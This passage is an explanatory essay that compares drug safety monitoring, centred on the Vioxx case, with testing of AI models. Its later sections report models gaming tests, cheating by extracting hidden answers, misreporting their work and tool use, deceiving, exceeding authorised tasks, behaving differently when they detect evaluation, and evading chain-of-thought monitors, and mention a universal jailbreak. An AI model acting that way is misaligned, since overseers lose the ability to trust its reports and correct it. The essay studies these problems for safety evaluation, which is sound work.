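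FDA usually corrects an approval by warning about the drug's risks and seldom by withdrawing it. Of the 123 actions, 61 were new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a label, 59 were safety communications, which tell the public about a newly recognised risk, and only three were withdrawals. Patient Care Online names the withdrawn drugs as the painkiller valdecoxib and the bowel drug tegaserod, both because of heart risks, and the psoriasis drug efalizumab, because of a rare brain disease.

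In a newer count, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 130 (23%) of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 had needed a safety action by the end of 2024. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 1.4% of the 560 had left the market for safety reasons, 14.5% had received new boxed warnings and 13.8% had prompted safety communications.

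Doernberg and colleagues studied whether a 2007 law made a difference. It let FDA order further studies of approved drugs, and order label changes that manufacturers would not agree to. Before the law took effect, 20.7% of new drugs had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. Among the drugs that had an action in that time, the typical wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The lower percentage could mean that the drugs were safer or that nobody has noticed the harm yet. Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach a first action, probably because so few people take them.

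### A painkiller and a fivefold difference

Neither count includes the best-known failure of the period, Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), because FDA approved it in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2, and trials confirmed that it was easier on the stomach.

Theory was less helpful in predicting the drug's effect on the heart. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) lists several ways blocking COX-2 could do harm, such as raising blood pressure and lowering the level of prostacyclin, a substance that reduces clotting. But COX-2 is also active in the inflamed deposits that narrow arteries, so blocking it might have protected the heart.

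In March 2000 Merck finished VIGOR, a trial that compared a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks were five times as common on rofecoxib. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

It was a lot to ask of naproxen. If naproxen prevents a share s of heart attacks and rofecoxib has no effect, the ratio between the groups is

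1/(1 − s),

and for this to equal 5, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the studies of people taking naproxen in ordinary life and found a reduction of about 14%, which would produce a ratio of only 1.16. Chance could have widened the gap, but it would have had to widen it a great deal.

FDA received the results in June 2000 but did not change the label until April 2002, according to the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, testified at the same hearing that the change was not in the label's "Warnings" section and did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose (written testimony, Graham 2004).

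*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* also combined the randomised trials, and concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years before it was. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk of heart attack on rofecoxib was 2.3 times the risk on other painkillers or placebo (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3).

Merck's chief executive told the Senate that the combined trials had shown no difference from placebo until 2004, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Joseph Ross and colleagues later checked this claim using only the placebo-controlled trials, published and unpublished. They found that the data up to December 2000 showed 2.18 times the risk of death or a clotting event, although the confidence interval of 0.93 to 5.81 just included 1, which would mean no effect. By June 2001, the increase was statistically significant.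 Merck called their methods flawed, and MDedge, a medical news site, notes that all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing Merck.

### The trial that ended its sale

The decisive trial, APPROVe, was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier and colleagues planned to give patients either 25 milligrams a day or a placebo for three years. An independent board monitored the safety data but had no formal rule for when to stop the trial. On 30 September 2004, about two months before the planned end, the investigators stopped the trial on the board's advice, and Merck withdrew the drug the same day.

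| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The clotting events, which include the heart attacks, occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that the harm came to light "only by happenstance", in a trial with a different purpose.

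It now looks doubtful that short courses were safe, even though the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports the final analysis, which followed most of the patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment. Heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths affected 59 patients in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change much over time, and the data were consistent with a risk that rose early and lasted for a year after treatment ended.

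Estimates of the total harm from Vioxx in the United States vary widely. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) reports that an FDA memo by Graham estimated 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths from 1999 to 2003. Two weeks later, Graham told the Senate that this figure was extremely conservative. Using the risks from Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases, and he thought 30 to 40% of those people had probably died. That would be 26,000 to 55,600 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004), which adds that his superior at the FDA disputed the estimates.

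The range is wide because every estimate multiplies a small, uncertain excess by a large number of users. Patients on rofecoxib in APPROVe had about 0.42 extra heart attacks per 100 patient-years. About 20 million people reportedly took the drug. If they took it for an average of six months, or 10 million patient-years in total, there would have been 42,000 extra heart attacks. If they took it for an average of a year, there would have been 84,000. Nobody knows the average duration precisely, and many users took a higher dose or had weaker hearts than the trial's patients. The share who died is also uncertain. In the published version of Graham's study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), 27% of the cases were fatal, a little below the range he gave the Senate.

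### Why doctors did not notice

At APPROVe's rates, a doctor with 20 patients on rofecoxib would have seen 0.30 clotting events a year instead of 0.16, or about one extra event every seven years. Some patients in such a group would have heart attacks even without the drug.

Regulators rely partly on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect that a drug has done harm. The reports don't reveal how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. So analysts compare proportions. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which Britain's drug regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*:

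ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the harm) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it).

For example, suppose regulators have 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. Among a million reports about other drugs, 2,000 do. The ratio is

(20/1,000) ÷ (2,000/1,000,000) = 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 to 15.5. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives a typical set of criteria for a signal. The ratio must be at least 2, there must be at least three cases, and two statistical checks must make chance an unlikely explanation. The liver failures pass easily.

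Now suppose the new drug causes heart attacks instead. Heart attacks are common, so say they make up 3% of the reports about other drugs. About 30 of the new drug's 1,000 reports would then mention one even if the drug were harmless. Add 18 heart attacks that the drug did cause, which is also the number of extra liver failures in the first example, and the ratio is

(48/1,000) ÷ 3% = 1.6.

This is below 2, so the same number of injured patients produces no signal. The example also makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that doctors report both harms equally often. In fact, they are less likely to suspect a drug when the harm is a heart attack.

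The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the new drug also caused nausea, and this led to another 1,000 reports, liver failure would make up 1% of the drug's reports and the ratio would drop from 10 to 5, even though the risk of liver failure would be no lower. The thresholds are conventions. *Therapeutic class-specific signal detection of bradycardia associated with propranolol hydrochloride* required a ratio of at least 3. Analysts therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as an estimate of risk.

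Graham said he had worried about rofecoxib from November 2000 because millions of people used it and it might slightly increase the risk of a common illness. Spontaneous reports are least useful in such cases, which are also the ones in which the most people get hurt.

### Counting the patients who were not harmed

Detecting an increase in a common illness requires counting everyone who took the drug, including the people who stayed well. FDA built its Sentinel system for this after the 2007 law required it to monitor approved drugs actively. Health insurers and hospital groups keep their own records of prescriptions and diagnoses but arrange them in a common format. FDA sends out a program, and each organisation runs it on its own records and returns the totals, so FDA doesn't need to collect everybody's medical files.

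The two methods can work together. FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence* lists a Sentinel study of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Earlier reports had linked such drugs to inflammation of small blood vessels in the skin. The study followed groups of patients through their insurance claims.

Sentinel would have had enough patients to detect the excess of heart attacks among those taking rofecoxib. At APPROVe's rates, 100,000 patient-years on the drug would include about 690 heart attacks, compared with 270 without it. It would have been harder to tell whether the drug caused the difference, because no one assigned these patients at random, and doctors may prefer a new painkiller for patients who are older and frailer. Insurance records also often omit smoking and aspirin bought without a prescription. Before 2004, some observational studies of rofecoxib found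 no effect on the heart, while others found one only at high doses.

Graham's study reduced this problem by comparing rofecoxib with celecoxib, its most common alternative, which doctors presumably gave to similar patients. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.47 times as high on ordinary doses of rofecoxib as on celecoxib, and 3.58 times as high on larger doses. A risk that rises with the dose is harder to explain by differences between the patients, though the confidence interval for ordinary doses, 0.99 to 2.17, narrowly included 1, which would mean no difference. Graham finished his main analyses in August 2004, after nearly three years of work and weeks before Merck withdrew the drug.

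If a drug is dangerous only for some patients or in some circumstances, FDA can restrict its use. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. After the antibiotic Trovan caused liver failure, doctors could no longer prescribe it to outpatients. Under the 2007 law, FDA can require such safeguards for any drug with a serious risk, such as having pharmacists withhold the drug until a test result arrives.

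Advice alone tends to do less. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver, came off the British market in December 1997. The FDA kept it on sale in the United States until March 2000, relying on measures that Graham calls "utterly ineffective". Graham was a critic of the agency and had pressed for the drug's withdrawal, but the label change for rofecoxib seems to have achieved just as little.

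### Why people put up with missed harm

Drug regulators know that some of the drugs they approve will turn out to be dangerous, and most people accept this. They can accept it partly because a drug harms each patient separately. One patient's heart attack doesn't make another's more likely, so the total harm can't grow much faster than the number of people who take the drug. This gives regulators time to learn from the first patients harmed.

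But scattered harm is also easy to overlook. Graham asked the senators to imagine 500 to 900 airliners crashing, two to four a week for five years. Aviation authorities would have grounded the fleet within days. The heart attacks, however, happened separately, in different towns, and the families had no reason to suspect a drug.

Doctors and patients can also stop using a drug. About two million people were taking rofecoxib when Merck withdrew it, and they could stop the next day. Stopping does not undo the damage, and it came too late for several patients who took fialuridine, the hepatitis drug.

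The person who takes a drug usually bears its risks and gets its benefits, and so can weigh one against the other. A cancer patient may reasonably accept risks that would be unacceptable in a headache remedy. Rofecoxib was worth the risk for some people with severe arthritis and a history of bleeding ulcers. For someone with a sore knee and a low risk of ulcers, it carried the same danger to the heart but offered little benefit over naproxen.

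This weighing is possible only if doctors and patients know the risks, and their lack of information was the clearest failure in the rofecoxib case. For 22 months, the FDA had VIGOR's results but the drug's label did not mention them. Merck kept advertising the drug, which earned the company $2.5 billion in 2003.

Other people can sometimes make up for a regulator's lapse. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, calls doctors, insurers and whistleblowers a second line of defence in medicine. It points out that AI has no equivalent of the doctor's duty to act in the patient's interest, and that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people without telling them. Those people can't weigh the benefits against the risks or opt out.

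### Weak evidence and slow approval

Critics say that the FDA leaves too much for this second stage to catch. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA's faster routes to approval often rely on fewer and shorter trials, some of which measure a stand-in such as tumour size instead of how long patients live. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) find in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the number of studies supporting an approval has fallen steadily since 2016. Fewer studies don't necessarily mean weaker evidence, since one large trial can provide better evidence than several small ones.

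Some evidence links haste to later safety problems. In Downing and colleagues' data, drugs with accelerated approval, which FDA can grant based on a stand-in for clinical benefit, had later safety actions at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. For drugs approved just before FDA's deadline for a decision, the rate was 1.9 times that of others. But a short review doesn't seem to be dangerous by itself. Drugs that FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others, perhaps because the clearest cases get the quickest reviews.

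Graham objected that the office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, so acting meant admitting its own mistake. The office also treated a drug as safe until somebody proved harm at the usual level of statistical significance. By that standard, Ross's figures for December 2000 showed no harm, although the best estimate was that rofecoxib doubled the risk. Graham compared this to leaving your umbrella at home because the forecast gives only an 80% chance of rain. Requiring statistical significance makes sense before approval, because it keeps useless drugs off the market, but requiring it for a suspected harm can keep a harmful drug on the market.

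The usual objection to requiring more evidence is that delay also causes deaths. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at FDA's headquarters because people were dying while the agency waited for data on new treatments. Such deaths are even harder to detect than those caused by rofecoxib, because no one can identify the patients an unapproved drug would have saved.

Whether delay is worth it depends mostly on how much good the drug does. Suppose a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year, but there is a 10% chance that it also kills 8,000 a year through a side effect. Another year of trials would reveal the side effect, while doctors would need four years to notice it after approval. Approving the drug now has a 90% chance of saving 5,000 extra people and a 10% chance of costing a net 3,000 lives in each of four years:

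0.9 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 4 × 3,000 = +3,300 lives.

So FDA should approve it. If the drug is a painkiller that would save only 200 lives a year, by preventing bleeding ulcers, the same sum gives

0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 4 × 7,800 = −2,940 lives,

and FDA should wait. The numbers are invented, but the activists had a drug of the first kind in mind, and rofecoxib was closer to the second. Better monitoring helps in both cases. If doctors noticed the painkiller's side effect after one year instead of four, the expected loss from approving it early would shrink from 2,940 lives to 600.

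## AI models: does behaviour under test show behaviour in use?

Drug trials, boiler inspections and bomb tests are useful because the thing tested behaves in the test much as it will in use. AI developers need the same to be true of their models. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety policies that tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds, and they rely partly on tests to judge whether a model has reached one.

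A model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use for three reasons. People may use the model for tasks that the tests didn't cover. The developer may change the model, or the tools it works with, after testing. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Drug regulators already deal with patients unlike those in the trials, and an Ariane 5 engine failed when it was connected to pipes unlike those on its test stand, but drugs and engines can't recognise a test.

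Developers often change their models. In 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this version was better at AI research than the released one. METR's results were therefore unlikely to understate the released model's ability in that field, but they couldn't show whether later training had changed its conduct. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports such a change in a model that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained in 2025 to avoid deception, which became more deceptive again after further training on performance alone.

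### Why bacteria are a closer comparison than engines

An injector responds to a bomb as it would to any other shock, and engineers' preference for injectors that recover doesn't change how it behaves. Bacteria do change in response to treatment. Penicillin killed most staphylococci when doctors began using it in the early 1940s, but by 1948 more than half of the samples at one London hospital were resistant. The early trials had correctly shown how the drug affected the bacteria of their day. Its use then killed the susceptible bacteria and left the resistant ones to multiply.

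Training can select among models in a way similar to selection among bacteria, although bacteria don't recognise a trial either. Developers adjust a model until it does well on their tests. If one version behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, both get the same score, which gives the developer no reason to prefer the first.

Doctors treat tuberculosis with isoniazid and rifampicin together because the bacteria can adapt to either drug alone. Roughly one bacterium in a million resists isoniazid and one in 100 million resists rifampicin. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one in 100 trillion resists both, and a patient has far fewer bacteria than that. Anthropic similarly intends to keep several parallel lines of argument for its models' safety, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models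 grow more capable*. But a single mutation that defeated both drugs would make the doctors' calculation wrong. The ability to recognise tests might act like such a mutation, because a model could use it to pass many different tests.

### The experiment with o3

In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models with 26 set-ups in more than 180 environments, which went well beyond the situations used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3, the improvement that Feakins and colleagues cite, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

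However, the models often wrote in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it answers, that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added similar ones. Some of the improvement therefore depended on the models' reasoning that they were being tested, and The Decoder concludes that it is unclear how much would carry over to ordinary use.

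The Decoder also reports that the training made the models more explicit about suspecting a test. OpenAI has since said that evaluation awareness has affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

### How much recognition can distort a result

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases that it takes for tests and in 5% of those that it takes for real. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Testers will then see it misbehave in

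0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 1.0%

of cases, while users will see

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%.

More generally, let s be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and u the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. Let a and b be its rates of misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test and when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

test rate − real rate = (s − u) × (a − b).

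The distortion disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use, so that s = u, or if it behaves the same either way, so that a = b.

For traditional tests, s − u is large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. The model labelled 98.9 to 100% of records in six groups of tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

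Figures from different companies are hard to compare. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the same question can get one model to identify tests accurately and another to do little better than chance. The ranking of models can also depend on which model produced the real-world records.

Relying on what models write about being tested is riskier still. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have mentioned them less often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that researchers examined the internal workings of one of Anthropic's Mythos models and found that it was recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

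The other factor, a − b, varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

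A model may also behave worse when it recognises a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. All six models they studied did worse at respecting warnings in a test than in roughly similar real programming work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Test results depended most on what a model thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting planted malicious instructions, perhaps because a model that expects a trick ignores a genuine warning.

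Evaluation awareness can distort test results in either direction, and for the same model the distortion may depend on what the model infers about a particular test. Testers therefore can't correct for it by adding a fixed allowance.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a programming task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and then estimates the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

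GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
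| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, four cheat and two fail. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the horizon is below 16 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 67% (four of six), and counting them as successes gives 80%, so in both cases the horizon is above 16 hours. Long tasks influence the estimate most, and METR had no data left for several of them after it discarded the cheating attempts.

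The best rule depends on what the tester wants to know. An employer who wants work done within the rules should count cheating as failure. But a tester worried about what the model could do shouldn't take cheating as proof that it couldn't do the task honestly, and might count finding the hidden answers as a dangerous ability in itself.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond others in programming and research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and a prediction from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

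METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The F-1 engine could also run quietly without being stable, but its engineers could test its stability by setting off a bomb inside it.

### Tests made from real conversations

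OpenAI's main reply is to build tests mostly from ordinary use, so that they look like it. Williams and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed the final answer, and had the next model write a new one. Another model checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers took the share of bad answers as their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

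GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Because s and u are so close, the formula gives hardly any distortion, even for a model that behaves very differently in conversations it classifies as tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The method also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven of 13 using OpenAI's usual difficult prompts.

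Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a simpler guess, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, and the results were less favourable. Meteorologists make a similar check when they compare a forecast with the guess that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. The forecasts of misbehaviour were better than the guess for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not better overall. Among all 20 kinds, 11 had rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about in advance, and the forecasts beat the guess for eight of those.

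The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The error came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live service. If the set-up had been a perfect copy, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that changing inputs cause fairly small errors, at least while the new model does much the same work as the old one. If a new model can do much more, people will ask it for things that the old conversations don't contain.

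The method also simulates only one answer at a time, and in these experiments it couldn't be expected to measure misbehaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, programs built on the model, and conversations with attached files.

Work with tools is harder to imitate because the test must supply files, websites and error messages. For 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's staff, researchers had another model invent the tools' responses. A version of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code and a store of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to what guessing would produce. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns a test that looks realistic to one generation of models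 may look artificial to the next.

Outside evaluators can't easily repeat this work, because OpenAI and other developers usually cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough for a rough check.

### Looking for the recognition inside the model

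Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it takes a situation for a test, whether or not it writes this down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An investigator with interpretability tools examines a record of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model. The share of records scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

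These figures suggest that recognition often influences behaviour, but they don't show whether it makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving this out. The difference between a and b in the formula above therefore remains unknown.

Researchers can estimate that difference by suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested, then running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. The method resembles altering the chain of thought in the o3 experiment, but it can also affect recognition that the model doesn't write down. How well it works depends on whether researchers have found the right signal and can suppress it without disturbing anything else. According to Business Standard, Anthropic accepts that its measurements are imperfect and that its models may recognise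 tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

### When tests did catch a problem

Tests have still found serious faults in recent models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

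The decision is good evidence that tests can detect bad behaviour and that a developer will sometimes act on the results at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about models that pass, because a model may have refrained from deceiving testers only because it recognised the test.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. Outsiders can't tell from these results alone how much of its acceptable score came from better conduct.

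OpenAI has some evidence that improving a model's test results can also improve its behaviour in use. In July 2026 OpenAI described failures that occurred while its staff used a model on long tasks. It paused that use, built tests from the failures, and found that improving the model's performance on those tests also made it behave more safely in real work. Tests of this kind cover failures that have already happened.

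### No scale from mild to severe

AI testers could use less realistic tests if they had a scale for how severe a test is, as boiler inspectors do with pressure. Littlewood and Strigini argued that ordinary software has no such scale.

Task length comes closest to linking behaviour under test with behaviour in use. Models complete long tasks less often than short ones, so METR can usually estimate a model's time horizon. But a model is not necessarily more likely to do harm on a long task, and one that does not cheat during a ten-hour task may cheat in the first minute of a different one.

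Hostile prompts don't provide an obvious scale either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports on tests by the startup Gray Swan, which used 15 attacks that try to influence a model with disguised malicious instructions. Success rates ranged from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against an Nvidia model. These rates rank the models, but an inspector's scale would have to rank the attacks by severity. A model that withstood a severe attack would also have to withstand all the milder ones, and the order would have to be the same for every model. Testers could check this by comparing which attacks defeat which models.

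The available results give little reason to expect such an order. The sentence about a benchmark had a large effect on Fable 5.2 and almost none on Fable 5.1. Even rates of cheating depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan put the rate at 4.1% for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, while peralice found about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on different tasks.

### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Forecasting could largely settle the dispute. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish how often it expected each kind of misbehaviour, and after release it would count the cases in real use. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came close to this. Williams and colleagues finalised them before looking at the outcomes, but used a method they had changed after the model's release. A stricter trial would also settle the method before release and let outsiders check the count.

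A manageable number of conversations is enough to check a forecast for common faults. If a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 is right, 300,000 independent conversations should contain about 30 cases, though the count would usually vary between 19 and 41 by chance. A count of 60 would show that the forecast was much too low.

To persuade sceptics, the forecasts would have to beat the guess that nothing will change, and keep doing so through several generations of models. They would also have to work for models like Fable 5.2, which seem to behave very differently when told about a test. If they did, developers would have the kind of regularity that Stanovsky and colleagues say is missing, even if nobody could derive it. If models misbehaved little in simulated conversations but much more in real ones, the sceptics would be right about those models.

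The same automated checker counts misbehaviour before and after release, and it often relies on the model's chain of thought to detect deception. If a model hid its intentions from the checker both times, the forecast would match the count after release, but both would be too low.

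## AI models: how rare failure can be shown to be, and how much harm it may do

Even if a model behaved in tests exactly as it does in use, it might fail too rarely for testers to notice. AI developers can run far more trials than drug companies. A million independent, representative runs may take only days, and if none fails, they put the failure rate below 3 in a million. A drug trial with 1,500 patients and no failures puts it below about 1 in 500.

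But people use a popular model far more often than they take any drug. Suppose they use it a billion times a day:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number may be much lower. A developer can also tolerate a few failures in the tests. The bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n with one failure in n runs, and to about 17/n with ten.

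Three billion runs are affordable if each is a short answer. At one cent each, they would cost $30 million. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a fixed level of ability falls about 13-fold each year, which would cut the cost to $2.3 million a year later. But Epoch AI based this on the cost of answering difficult multiple-choice questions, and developers mostly need to test their newest model, which may cost as much to run as the last one did. Long tasks are also much more expensive. If each run took an hour, three billion runs would take a million copies of the model four months.

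Testers also need a way to tell which runs failed. An automatic checker that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs would raise 300,000 false alarms in three billion runs. If the checker misses a fifth of real failures, a clean record over n runs supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only 3.75/n, rather than 3/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, a clean record provides no bound on the rate of that kind.

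Random runs reveal little about deliberate attacks either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a method for getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A million ordinary conversations might never include that method, but anyone who learned it could make the model fail almost every time. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

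### Harm that nobody can put right

Suppose each failure is a mistaken refund that costs $20 to correct. At 3,000 failures a day, the total is $60,000 a day, which a large company can budget for. Customers complain, and the developer counts the complaints and corrects the model. A large trial followed by monitoring, as with drugs, may provide enough evidence for harms like this, because each one is small and people can stop them from continuing.

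A failure rate counts every failure equally, though. If one failure in 100,000 were a disaster, 3,000 failures a day would lead to a disaster about once a month. By the rule of three, meeting Buhl and colleagues' target for events that kill a thousand people, a chance below one in ten million a year, would take a clean record equivalent to

3 ÷ (1/10,000,000) = 30 million years

of ordinary use. Having more users doesn't make the target easier. If people use the model ten times as often, the evidence builds up ten times as fast, but each use also has to be ten times safer. At a billion uses a day, 30 million years comes to about 10¹⁹ runs.

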